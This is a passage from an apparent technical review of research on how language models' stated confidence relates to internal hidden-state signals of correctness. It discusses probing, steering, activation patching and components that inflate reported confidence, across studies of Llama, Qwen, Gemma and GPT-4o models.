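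Newer detectors transfer better to new question sets, but not uniformly. *TriLens* (2026) trains each method on one of four question sets and tests it on another. Azaria and Mitchell's method averaged 0.78 on the set it was trained on and 0.68 on the others, while the new method averaged 0.91 and 0.85. The *DRIFT* (2026) detector mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.88 on new sets when it read only the question. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), however, neither the new method nor a standard linear probe transferred robustly among three question sets.

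The detector in *DRIFT* never sees the answer, so it can transfer only something like the question's difficulty or familiarity. That helps a model decide whether to hedge at all, but it can't help with an error on a familiar subject.

### A readable signal need not be a working one

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the signal. Later layers read the hidden state through their own weights. If the probe's direction $w$ is at right angles to every direction those layers read, moving the hidden state along $w$ does not affect the answer or its tone. Testing whether the model uses the signal requires experiments that alter the model's activations.

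The probe is also trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, which the model lacked. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the hidden state encodes. Suppose a hidden state encodes that a question is about a record label, and the model usually gets such questions wrong. A probe can learn from the marked answers that the model's answer is probably wrong whenever the question is about a record label, even if nothing in the model has made that connection.

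If a simple classifier can find a pattern in a model's hidden states that predicts whether its answers are correct, further training can in principle teach the model to act on that pattern. Whether the model already does so therefore matters less for the lack-of-access explanation than it may seem.

### Which errors a model could flag

Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse 1,000 questions on which it made unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. The model then refused 82% of new questions that produced unassociated errors. It refused 28% of the questions that produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had answered correctly. When the researchers instead trained it to refuse questions that produced associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

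Probes recognize errors most easily when the model's wrong answers differ from one attempt to the next. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict, from a single trivia answer, how the model would behave over 30 attempts. The probes identified cases in which it would give more than ten different answers with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.90, but their AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for cases in which it would repeat the same wrong answer at least half the time.

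A model therefore has enough information to flag most of its guesses about obscure people, books and dates, such as the birthday for which DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, even when it states them without hedging. But some errors come from misconceptions and strong associations, such as naming Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital. The model will probably repeat these with high token probabilities and hidden states much like those of a true answer.

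Associated errors are a minority overall but matter more for the subjects people ask about most. Among Llama 3 8B's answers about the least-read subjects in Cheang and colleagues' data, 94% were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-read subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%. If the model flagged every unassociated error and nothing else, 29% of its remaining answers across the whole set would be wrong, compared with 71% of all its answers. Some associated errors leave a weak internal signal, as the Volvo example and the AUROC of 0.69 show, but catching most of them would take an outside source, such as a search.

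## Comparisons of the internal signal with stated confidence

Hidden states contain some information about which answers are right. If a model produces its stated confidence separately from that information, the two should differ when researchers measure both on the same questions. The studies that make this comparison all measure the confidence a model states when asked, not the confidence its wording conveys when it answers unprompted.

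### Two directions in one model

Miao and Ungar studied open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). One prompt asked the model to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. Another asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to attempt a solution. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

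A linear probe trained on the solving prompt predicted the share of 50 attempts that the model would get right, and a second probe, trained on the rating prompt, predicted the rating. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy grouped into bins. On test questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the rating probe explained up to 85% of the variation in ratings.

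A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy probe and the rating probe stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and they base their argument for separate generation on this result.

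They also computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. With a prompt for both a rating and a solution in one pass, it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of working on a hard problem for a sign that it is doing well.

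The experiment's design makes that explanation doubtful. The combined prompt told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and the researchers recorded the hidden state before the model did either, so no reasoning had taken place. The prompts also ended differently, which alone could change what the hidden state contains. The rating-only prompt ended with "Confidence:", where the number comes next, and the combined prompt ended with the format for the final answer.

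*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that reasoning had little effect on stated confidence. A forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answered the same questions with and without its usual reasoning. Its average confidence per question was nearly the same both times, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.90 between the two on three question sets.

### What a cosine leaves out

A small cosine between two probes doesn't show that their readings are unrelated. If the probes have weights $w$ and $v$ and the hidden state is $h$, their readings vary together across questions according to

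$$\text{Cov}(w \cdot h,\; v \cdot h) = w^\top \Sigma\, v,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. It records how much each number in the hidden state varies and how the numbers vary together. The cosine depends on $w^\top v$, which leaves $\Sigma$ out. A cosine of zero guarantees uncorrelated readings only if all the numbers vary equally and independently of one another.

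Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The accuracy probe reads only $h_1$, so $w = (1, 0)$, and the confidence probe reads only $h_2$, so $v = (0, 1)$. The directions are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. But $w^\top \Sigma\, v = 0.8$, so the probes' readings have a correlation of 0.8. A model built like this would state more confidence on the questions it usually gets right.

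Subtracting averages measures something else again. If the hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average of the cases with high readings of $w$ minus the average of those with low readings points along $\Sigma w$. In the example, $\Sigma w = (1, 0.8)$ and $\Sigma v = (0.8, 1)$, which have a cosine of 0.98. The table adds two more examples:

| Variance of $h_1$, variance of $h_2$, covariance | $w$ | $v$ | Cosine of the weights | Cosine of the differences in averages | Correlation of the readings |
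|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.8 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1, 0.8 | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 1) | −0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| 4, 1, 0 | (1, 2.5) | (−1, 2) | 0.66 | −0.52 | 0.11 |

This is how Miao and Ungar could get a cosine near zero with one method and +0.26 with the other. In the last row, the cosine between the differences in averages is clearly negative, although the readings have a slight positive correlation. A cosine of −0.63 therefore doesn't show that a model gives lower ratings on questions it gets right. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the ratings with accuracy directly.

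Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the cosine between two probes is not enough to compare their readings. Miao and Ungar found that 200 directions held more than 96% of the variation in hidden states several thousand numbers long. Unrelated directions in a space that large are also almost always nearly perpendicular, and with 4,000 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. Even two probes for the same property can have a low cosine, because many different sets of weights give similar readings.

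Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and ran four more tests, on groups of directions. Two of them measure only geometry. In the first, the average angle between the accuracy group and the rating group was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random groups. In the second, they deleted the accuracy directions from the hidden states, and a rating probe still explained 96% to 99% as much variation as before. The second test can't detect a correlation, because deleting $h_1$ from the two-number example leaves $h_2$ unchanged, although their correlation is 0.8.

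The other two tests use the readings themselves. In the first, the highest correlation between any combination of accuracy directions and any combination of rating directions was 0.40 at one layer, and between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers. In the second, the accuracy directions alone explained at most 5.6% of the variation in ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. In the two-number example they would explain 64%. These results support Miao and Ungar much better than the cosine does. In a small base model, stated confidence was related to the signal that predicts accuracy, but only weakly.

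### Steering the rating

Miao and Ungar next changed the ratings by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's hidden states as it writes. To find the direction, they asked the model each question with eleven different framings, including one that told it to assume it was probably wrong and to rate most problems below 20, and one that added nothing. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings, then averaged these differences over the questions.

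Adding or subtracting this direction moved the ratings up or down in all three model families. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average rating was 45% without steering, 18% at the strongest push toward doubt and 86% at the strongest push toward confidence. A direction built from mathematics problems also changed Llama's ratings on trivia, but had little effect on Qwen2.5's, which averaged between 53% and 64%. Directions taken from base models moved the ratings of the assistants made from them, so post-training had not removed this way of controlling the rating.

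The largest vectors added were three-quarters as long as the typical hidden state, a very large change. The result shows that this direction can control the rating, but not that it does so when the model rates itself unaided. The direction may also represent the instruction to be cautious or confident, because the researchers used such instructions to produce it. They compared ratings within each question, which removed from the direction both the effect of difficulty and any information about which questions the model could answer.

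They then combined the probe with steering, choosing the steering strength that would produce a rating equal to the probe's estimate of the model's accuracy on a question. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen.

The improvement is large, but the accuracy estimates came from the probe, which was trained on records of how often the model answered each question correctly. Steering only made the model write the probe's estimate, and a program that displayed the estimate directly would presumably do about as well. As with other probes, the result shows that the model contains information about its accuracy, but not that it could use this information unaided.

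### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

If confidence ratings depend only weakly on accuracy, they may instead reflect whether the model is ready to stand by its answer, as Kumaran (2026) proposes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

In the experiment, a model first answered a question. In a separate step, it was shown the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Later it was shown the question and answer again and chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain, in which case the user would see "I don't know." The rating request didn't mention this later choice.

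Kumaran ran the test on four models answering without step-by-step reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, turned into multiple-choice questions with four options, and from the harder MMLU-Pro. For each model, Kumaran calculated how well the rating separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model later committed to from those it withheld. The AUROCs on SimpleQA were:

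| Model | Rating, right or wrong | Rating, commit or abstain | Token probability, right or wrong | Token probability, commit or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The ratings were nearly useless for spotting wrong answers but predicted fairly well whether the model would answer or abstain. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, they predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26. For token probabilities, the gap exceeded 0.05 in only two of the eight. Removing a cautionary passage from the decision prompt cut GPT-4o's abstentions on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the ratings still predicted decisions better than correctness.

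The models' decisions to withhold answers were only loosely related to whether the answers were correct. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers but also 65% of its right ones, and Gemma 4 withheld 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones. A rating that perfectly predicted these decisions would still be a poor guide to errors.

Kumaran also combined three signals in one statistical model: the ten-step rating, a rating from 0 to 100, and token probability. For correctness, token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variance, meaning that the other two signals couldn't account for that share. Each rating alone accounted for a median of 2%, and the three signals shared the rest. For the decision, the more useful of the two ratings alone accounted for 16% to 64%.

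These are shares of a small total, because the three signals together scored 0.04 to 0.22 for predicting correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. Token probabilities were the best available predictor, but they left most errors unexplained.

### The rival reading

Ratings could predict a model's decisions better than they predict correctness even if they were only estimates of correctness. Suppose a model roughly estimates the chance that its answer is right, reports that estimate, and abstains whenever it is below 50%. The report would predict the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but might predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.6. This gap of 0.4 would arise without any separate readiness to commit to an answer.

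To rule out this reading, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probability could predict, leaving a residual. If the token probability of an answer predicts a rating of 70% and the model's rating is 90%, the residual is +20 points. Kumaran reasoned that if a rating is an estimate of correctness plus random noise, the residual should be only noise and predict nothing. If the rating also reflects readiness to commit, the residual should predict the decision but not correctness.

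After the token probabilities were removed from the ten-step ratings, the residuals still predicted the decision in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). When the ratings were instead removed from the token probabilities, the residuals predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). The results varied by model. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's residual ratings predicted its decisions with an AUROC of only 0.54, so most of its ratings' predictive power had come from information they shared with the token probabilities.

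The analysis excludes random noise that enters only when the model writes its rating, but not a lasting error in the model's estimate. Suppose a model has evidence $t$ about its answer, misjudges that evidence by an amount $e$, reports $t + e$, and abstains when $t + e$ is low. Removing $t$ from the report leaves $e$, which predicts the decision but not correctness, and that is the pattern Kumaran found. Such a model would be honestly reporting the mistaken estimate it acts on.

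The experiment therefore can't distinguish readiness to commit from a mistaken belief in the answer. Kumaran partly allows for this, noting that a confidence signal need not match the truth to count as confidence. On either reading, the ratings contain a large component unrelated to correctness and omit correctness information that the token probabilities contain. Both findings support the separate-generation explanation. The prompts may also have contributed, because they described the answer as the model's own previous answer, and the earlier ownership experiment found that models rate their own answers more highly.

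Kumaran repeated the test with four models that reason step by step before answering. The ratings predicted decisions better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, by a median of 0.16. But token probabilities lost their advantage over the ratings, which predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had both measures. For the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B on MMLU-Pro, the ratings scored 0.70 and token probabilities scored 0.54. Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread across its long reasoning, and that the probability of the final answer reflects it poorly. The finding that ratings omit information contained in token probabilities may therefore not apply to current reasoning models.

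### The decision inside the model

Kumaran then trained probes on Gemma 4's hidden state just after its answer, before the model was asked to commit or abstain. A probe for that later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. Probes on the hidden state at the end of the question reached 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal appeared only after the options and the answer. This fits the earlier finding that a representation of confidence forms just after the answer.

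Gemma 4's decision whether to withhold an answer was probably easier to predict than the answer's correctness because the decision was the model's output on nearly the same text, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model. The two probes' directions had a cosine of −0.01, which proves little for the reasons already given. The probes' readings were probably nearly unrelated, but only because Gemma 4 withheld right and wrong answers at almost the same rate.

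For the steering test, Kumaran built one direction from Gemma 4's highest and lowest confidence ratings and another from its highest and lowest token probabilities. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers that best predicted the decision. In Gemma 3 it was about 0.80. The directions for verbal confidence and token probability therefore overlap considerably in these models, unlike the two probes that Miao and Ungar compared.

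Kumaran removed the part of Gemma 4's rating direction that overlaps with the token-probability direction, then added the rest to the hidden state at the moment of decision. The added vector was 12% as long as the hidden state, a much weaker push than Miao and Ungar's strongest. Pushing toward low confidence made the model abstain more often, while pushing toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Adding the token-probability direction with the same overlap removed also changed the abstention rate.

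The experiment shows that activity associated with ratings can influence whether the model commits. The evidence doesn't establish Kumaran's further conclusion that the effect comes from something specific to verbal confidence. Removing the geometric overlap doesn't ensure that the remainder is independent of token probability, because two directions at right angles can still give correlated readings.

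*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities come from a common source. In one experiment, the hidden state of Gemma 3 27B just before it answered explained 39% of the variation in its confidence ratings and 58% of the variation in confidence based on token probabilities. But that hidden state predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, so the ratings would have been a weak guide to correctness even if the model had used all the information in it. On such questions, the model's lack of access to information about whether it is right explains more of the problem than the separate generation of its ratings does.

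The commitment account fits other models less well. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared three ways of asking five Qwen2.5 models how sure they were. One asked for a number from 0 to 100, another asked for a label such as "fairly confident", and the third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. The rank correlation between the numbers and the decisions to answer or pass was −0.07. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 87% of cases, but passed on more than a quarter of those questions. Because the numbers hardly varied, they couldn't track commitment any better than they tracked correctness.

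A correctness probe can also follow commitment in Qwen2.5 7B. *Not One Belief* trained a probe on the model's first reply and kept it fixed as the conversation continued. When the user spoke again, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. Researchers therefore can't assume that a probe measures correctness and a rating measures commitment just because they trained the probe on right and wrong answers.

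### Missing information or an inflated scale

Confidence ratings can be wrong because they lack the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones, or because they have that information but express it on an inflated scale. Suppose a model rates half its answers 95% and the other half 80%, but only 70% of the first half and 40% of the second half are right. Anyone who knows these figures can calibrate the ratings by relabeling 95% as 70% and 80% as 40%.

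Researchers can compare a probe with a model's stated confidence ratings on both AUROC and calibration error to tell whether the ratings are badly scaled or lack information. Changing the ratings' values without changing their order leaves their AUROC the same. If the probe has a lower calibration error than the ratings but the same AUROC, the ratings mainly have a problem of scale. If the probe also has a higher AUROC, it has information that the ratings lack.

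The July 2026 forecasting study, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found both patterns. Its main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, had been through reinforcement learning to predict news events. The others, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, are general models that the researchers left unchanged:

| Model | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the stated probability | ECE of the probe | ECE of the stated probability |
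|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Eternis-Forecaster 8B's stated probabilities separated right forecasts from wrong ones as well as the probe of its hidden states did. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above it. For example, forecasts stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time. This is a partial counterexample to the claim that models state their confidence separately from the correctness signal, because this model evidently used the relevant information and failed mainly at high probabilities.

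Equal AUROCs don't prove that the two signals are the same, since each could rank different answers highly. In a more direct second experiment, the researchers removed news articles from the prompt one at a time, or added a misleading article, and recorded how the probe and the stated probability changed. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases, and the rank correlation between the changes was 0.64. Unlike a cosine, this measures how the signals vary together.

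The match was worse on unfamiliar questions. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the AUROC of the stated probability fell to 0.587, and its calibration error rose to 0.178, compared with 0.140 for the probe. The example prompts also told the model that it would be scored by the Brier rule and explained the rule. Few chatbot users give such instructions, so the result may be a best case.

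For the two GLM models, the probe had an AUROC about 0.1 higher than the stated probability. Part of this lead may be an artifact, because in some responses the reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability, which the probe could read. Once the researchers excluded those responses, the lead was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air but only 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that stated probabilities omit information available inside the model is therefore clearer for GLM-4.5-Air.

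The Qwen2.5 models in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* show the same failure more plainly. The researchers compared three signals on 842 questions after adjusting the ratings to match accuracy, so little scale error remained. They then split the Brier score into its calibration and separation parts:

| Signal | Calibration error (lower is better) | Separation (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
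|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, in words | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Only 28% of the answers were right, so a model that rated every answer 28% would have a Brier score of 0.20. The ratings did only slightly better. After adjustment, they looked well calibrated because they stayed close to the average accuracy. But they separated right answers from wrong ones about half as well as a simple count of repeated answers, and better scaling couldn't fix that.

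Many models' confidence ratings are both inflated and less informative than the internal signal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of two reasoning models with a probe that read the hidden state between the model's reasoning and its answer. The probe was trained only on trivia. On questions about people, places and things, Qwen3-14B was right 27% of the time. Its ratings had an ECE of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.81, while the probe had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.91. The ratings were therefore far too high, but they still contained a good deal of information about which answers were right.

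Xi and colleagues argue that rescaling a rating rarely works because the rating tracks the model's willingness to commit. Their figures also suggest a simpler problem, that one correction can't suit every type of question. The calibration error of Qwen3-14B's ratings was 0.18 on trivia but 0.66 on SimpleQA, where only 7% of its answers were right. A correction that suited trivia would leave the SimpleQA ratings far too high. Choosing the right correction would require information about the type of question, which the rating lacks. For this model, the probe's calibration error stayed below 0.08 on all four question sets.

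Some evidence suggests that models lose this information on the way to the output. Xi and colleagues got their most reliable readings about 60% to 65% of the way through the layers, and readings closer to the output did worse on new question sets. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency in open models on three kinds of task. Its probes beat verbal confidence on all three, worked best in the middle layers and often became less well calibrated in the last ones. They also had lower calibration error when they read the hidden states after the model had solved the problem, so some of the information arises while the model works.

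Like Servedio and colleagues' probes, however, Xi and colleagues' probe was much better at judging questions than answers. When a model had given both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of only about 0.65, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score was hardly better than taking a majority vote. Ratings that used all the information in the probe would have the same weakness.

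## Experiments that change a model's internal activity

To find out what produces a model's confidence rating, researchers change the model's hidden states while it runs and check whether the output changes. Comparing the rating with a probe doesn't show this, because a probe can find a signal that the rest of the model never uses.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states, as Miao and Ungar did to raise and lower ratings. Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model rates an answer at 90%, but at only 10% after researchers scramble it. If they copy one hidden state from the normal run into the scrambled run and the rating returns to 90%, that hidden state is sufficient to produce the high rating. Ablation removes information, usually by replacing a hidden state with its average over many questions. If the rating then no longer varies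 with the question, it depended on that information.

These methods can also mislead. Ablation may have no effect because the same information reaches the output by another route, and a large change to the activations can put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. Researchers therefore often make the same change at a neighbouring token as a control.

### A confidence estimate just after the answer

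Kumaran and colleagues applied all three methods to verbal confidence. Gemma 3 27B first answered trivia questions. A later prompt contained each question and the model's answer, then a line break, then a request to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so the hidden state at the line break has no information about the request. If it contains a confidence estimate, the model formed that estimate before it was asked for a rating.

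To build a steering direction, the researchers took 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance" and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. All 50 answers were right, so the direction couldn't simply encode correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the last token before the answer. The model chooses the answer's first word at that last token, so the rating doesn't come straight from the activity that produces the answer.

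For the patching test, they replaced the tokens of the answer with averages, which dropped the ratings to the lowest category. They then restored one hidden state at a time and measured

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{damaged}}}{c_{\text{normal}} - c_{\text{damaged}}},$$

where $c$ is the reported confidence in each run. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token recovered none. If the damage had cut a rating from 85% to 5%, the patch would have brought it back to about 24%. The line break therefore holds enough information to raise a rating, but far from all of it.

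The researchers swapped the line-break state between questions to test whether that information concerns confidence or just the content of the answer. Putting the state from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings.

They also cut the connections that carry information between tokens. Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than a control cut did, so the model doesn't work out the rating from scratch when it reaches the colon. Cutting every later token off from the answer changed 70% of ratings, but only 40% changed when the line break alone kept its access to the answer. Much of the information evidently passes through the line break, but some takes other routes.

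The estimate is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities, such as the average and the lowest in the answer, together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and activity at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model really evaluates how well the answer fits the question. However, the average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75 for correctness, slightly above the 0.71 of the ratings, so the additional information didn't make the ratings better at identifying errors than this average.

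The estimate may also be less automatic than claimed, because the rating prompt begins by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave earlier. The prompt doesn't mention confidence before the line break, but this opening may lead the model to review its answer when an ordinary chat would not.

The main results held for numerical ratings, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for Qwen2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping worked but ablating the line break had no effect. The model's written reasoning also contained information about the rating, especially at its last token, and probably served as a second source of that information.

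### Checking answers and withholding them

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether activity at the line break helps a model catch its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B got 75.5% of trivia questions right, then saw each answer and said whether it was correct. It approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. At these rates, it would approve about 91 of every 100 answers, including 17 wrong ones, and reject about 9, including 8 wrong ones. A rejection was a reliable sign of an error, but an approved answer was only slightly more likely to be right than Gemma's answers overall.

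A probe at the line break predicted, with an AUROC of 0.96, which wrong answers Gemma would approve. The best combination of ratings and token probabilities reached only 0.72, so the ratings left out much of what determined the verdict. However, the probe predicted Gemma's verdicts, not whether the answers were correct, and Gemma approved two-thirds of these wrong answers.

When Gemma gave a second answer to every question, its accuracy rose to 79.2%. Among the wrong answers it changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while the ratings and token probabilities did no better than chance. The probe therefore detected some weak information about which errors the model could fix.

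*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* studied how models decide whether to answer a question. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then answered them again with an added option to abstain. The prompt falsely warned them that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 36% to 13% of the questions, but its right answers also fell, from 64% to 30%.

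Token probabilities and verbal confidence each helped predict whether a model would abstain, in all four models tested, even when the researchers controlled for the other. Verbal confidence did so even though it predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did. The later commitment study found the same pattern.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma. The strongest push toward doubt produced a 66.5% abstention rate and the strongest push toward confidence a 7.0% rate, compared with 28.2% without steering. The accuracy of the answers it did give hardly moved:

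| Strongest push | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward doubt | 20 | 14 | 59.2% |
| Toward confidence | 50 | 43 | 53.7% |

This direction removed right and wrong answers in similar proportions, whereas one that tracked correctness well would have removed mostly wrong answers. The signal that controls abstention therefore has little to do with whether the model knows the answer.

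The causal claim is somewhat circular. The steering direction was the difference between questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to the abstain option and questions on which that preference was weak, so steering along it partly amounts to pushing the model toward or away from abstaining. The paper attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering, but that measure includes the probability of the abstain option, which also largely determines whether the model abstains.

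In the last part of the experiment, the prompt set a confidence threshold and told models to abstain below it. Even when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The instruction had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings before choosing one that worked. A model can therefore have a usable confidence signal but apply it only under certain prompts.

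### Components that raise the reported number

These experiments trace confidence to the point where the model reports it, but they don't explain why the reported confidence is too high. *Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the parts of a model that inflate it. The study used two 3-billion-parameter assistants, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99.

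The researchers took answers that were wrong and replaced each with the true answer, leaving the rest of the conversation alone. They measured the model's leaning toward a high rating as

$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} z_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} z_c.$$

$z_c$ is the raw score the model gives to the first token of the number $c$, before it converts scores into probabilities. The set $\mathcal{H}$ contains six high numbers from 70 to 99, and $\mathcal{L}$ contains six low numbers from 0 to 30. Changes in $L$ correlated with changes in the stated number at 0.73 to 0.82.

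The true answer sometimes raised $L$ and sometimes lowered it. The researchers kept the cases in which it lowered $L$ sharply, where the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. They then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference. Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, preserved roughly 70% or more of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the leaning toward high numbers. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across question sets.

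A control experiment on Qwen tested whether the components respond to truth. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". The researchers substituted four kinds of answer:

| Substituted answer | Example | Change in $L$ | Shared with the original top ten components |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | "politician" | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another wording of the true answer | "political leader" | −8.24 | 9 |
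| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence dropped by about the same amount whether the new answer was true, plausible or absurd. The paper concludes that these components raise confidence in the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

That conclusion is reasonable for the cases the study selected, but those cases make it hard to tell indifference to truth from a firm mistake. A person who sincerely believed that Feilden was an architect would also doubt "politician", "priest" and "board game". The researchers had deliberately left out cases in which the true answer raised confidence. When they analysed those cases, none of the top ten components were in the first set. The model may therefore have other components that raise confidence for true answers, at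 least in some cases.

An answer doesn't get a high rating just by appearing in the assistant's turn, since the substitutes appeared there too and were rated much lower. Yet when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had a model rate all four options of multiple-choice questions in its own turn, the ratings added up to between 198% and 315%. They should total 100%, because only one option can be right. *Wired for Overconfidence* favoured questions on which the model rated its own answer far above the alternative, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

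A further comparison more clearly supports the view that models generate their stated confidence separately from their answers. The researchers used the same method to find the components that produce the answer. Only three of the top ten were also among the top ten for confidence, and a connection's importance for the answer was almost unrelated to its importance for confidence.

### Whether the repair made the ratings more informative

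The researchers then changed the activity of the ten most important components as the model gave its rating, either by replacing each component's activity with a fixed average or by subtracting a fraction of the direction associated with overconfidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying fame, the replacement cut Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161.

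An ECE that low does not by itself show that a model's stated certainty tracks its knowledge, because a model can also reach it by always reporting its average accuracy. At 20% accuracy, such a model would have a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, almost exactly Llama's score after the replacement.

Llama's accuracy on PopQA was probably close to 20%. The replacement and the three strongest steering settings all gave Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.163, as we would expect if the ratings had collapsed toward a single value. The method also makes such a collapse likely, since a fixed average contains nothing specific to the answer. The near-perfect ECE therefore isn't evidence that Llama became better at recognizing its errors, and Llama may have become worse at it.

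Milder steering did better. At half strength, Llama's ECE was higher, at 0.063, but its Brier score was better, at 0.146. If its accuracy was about 20%, its ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

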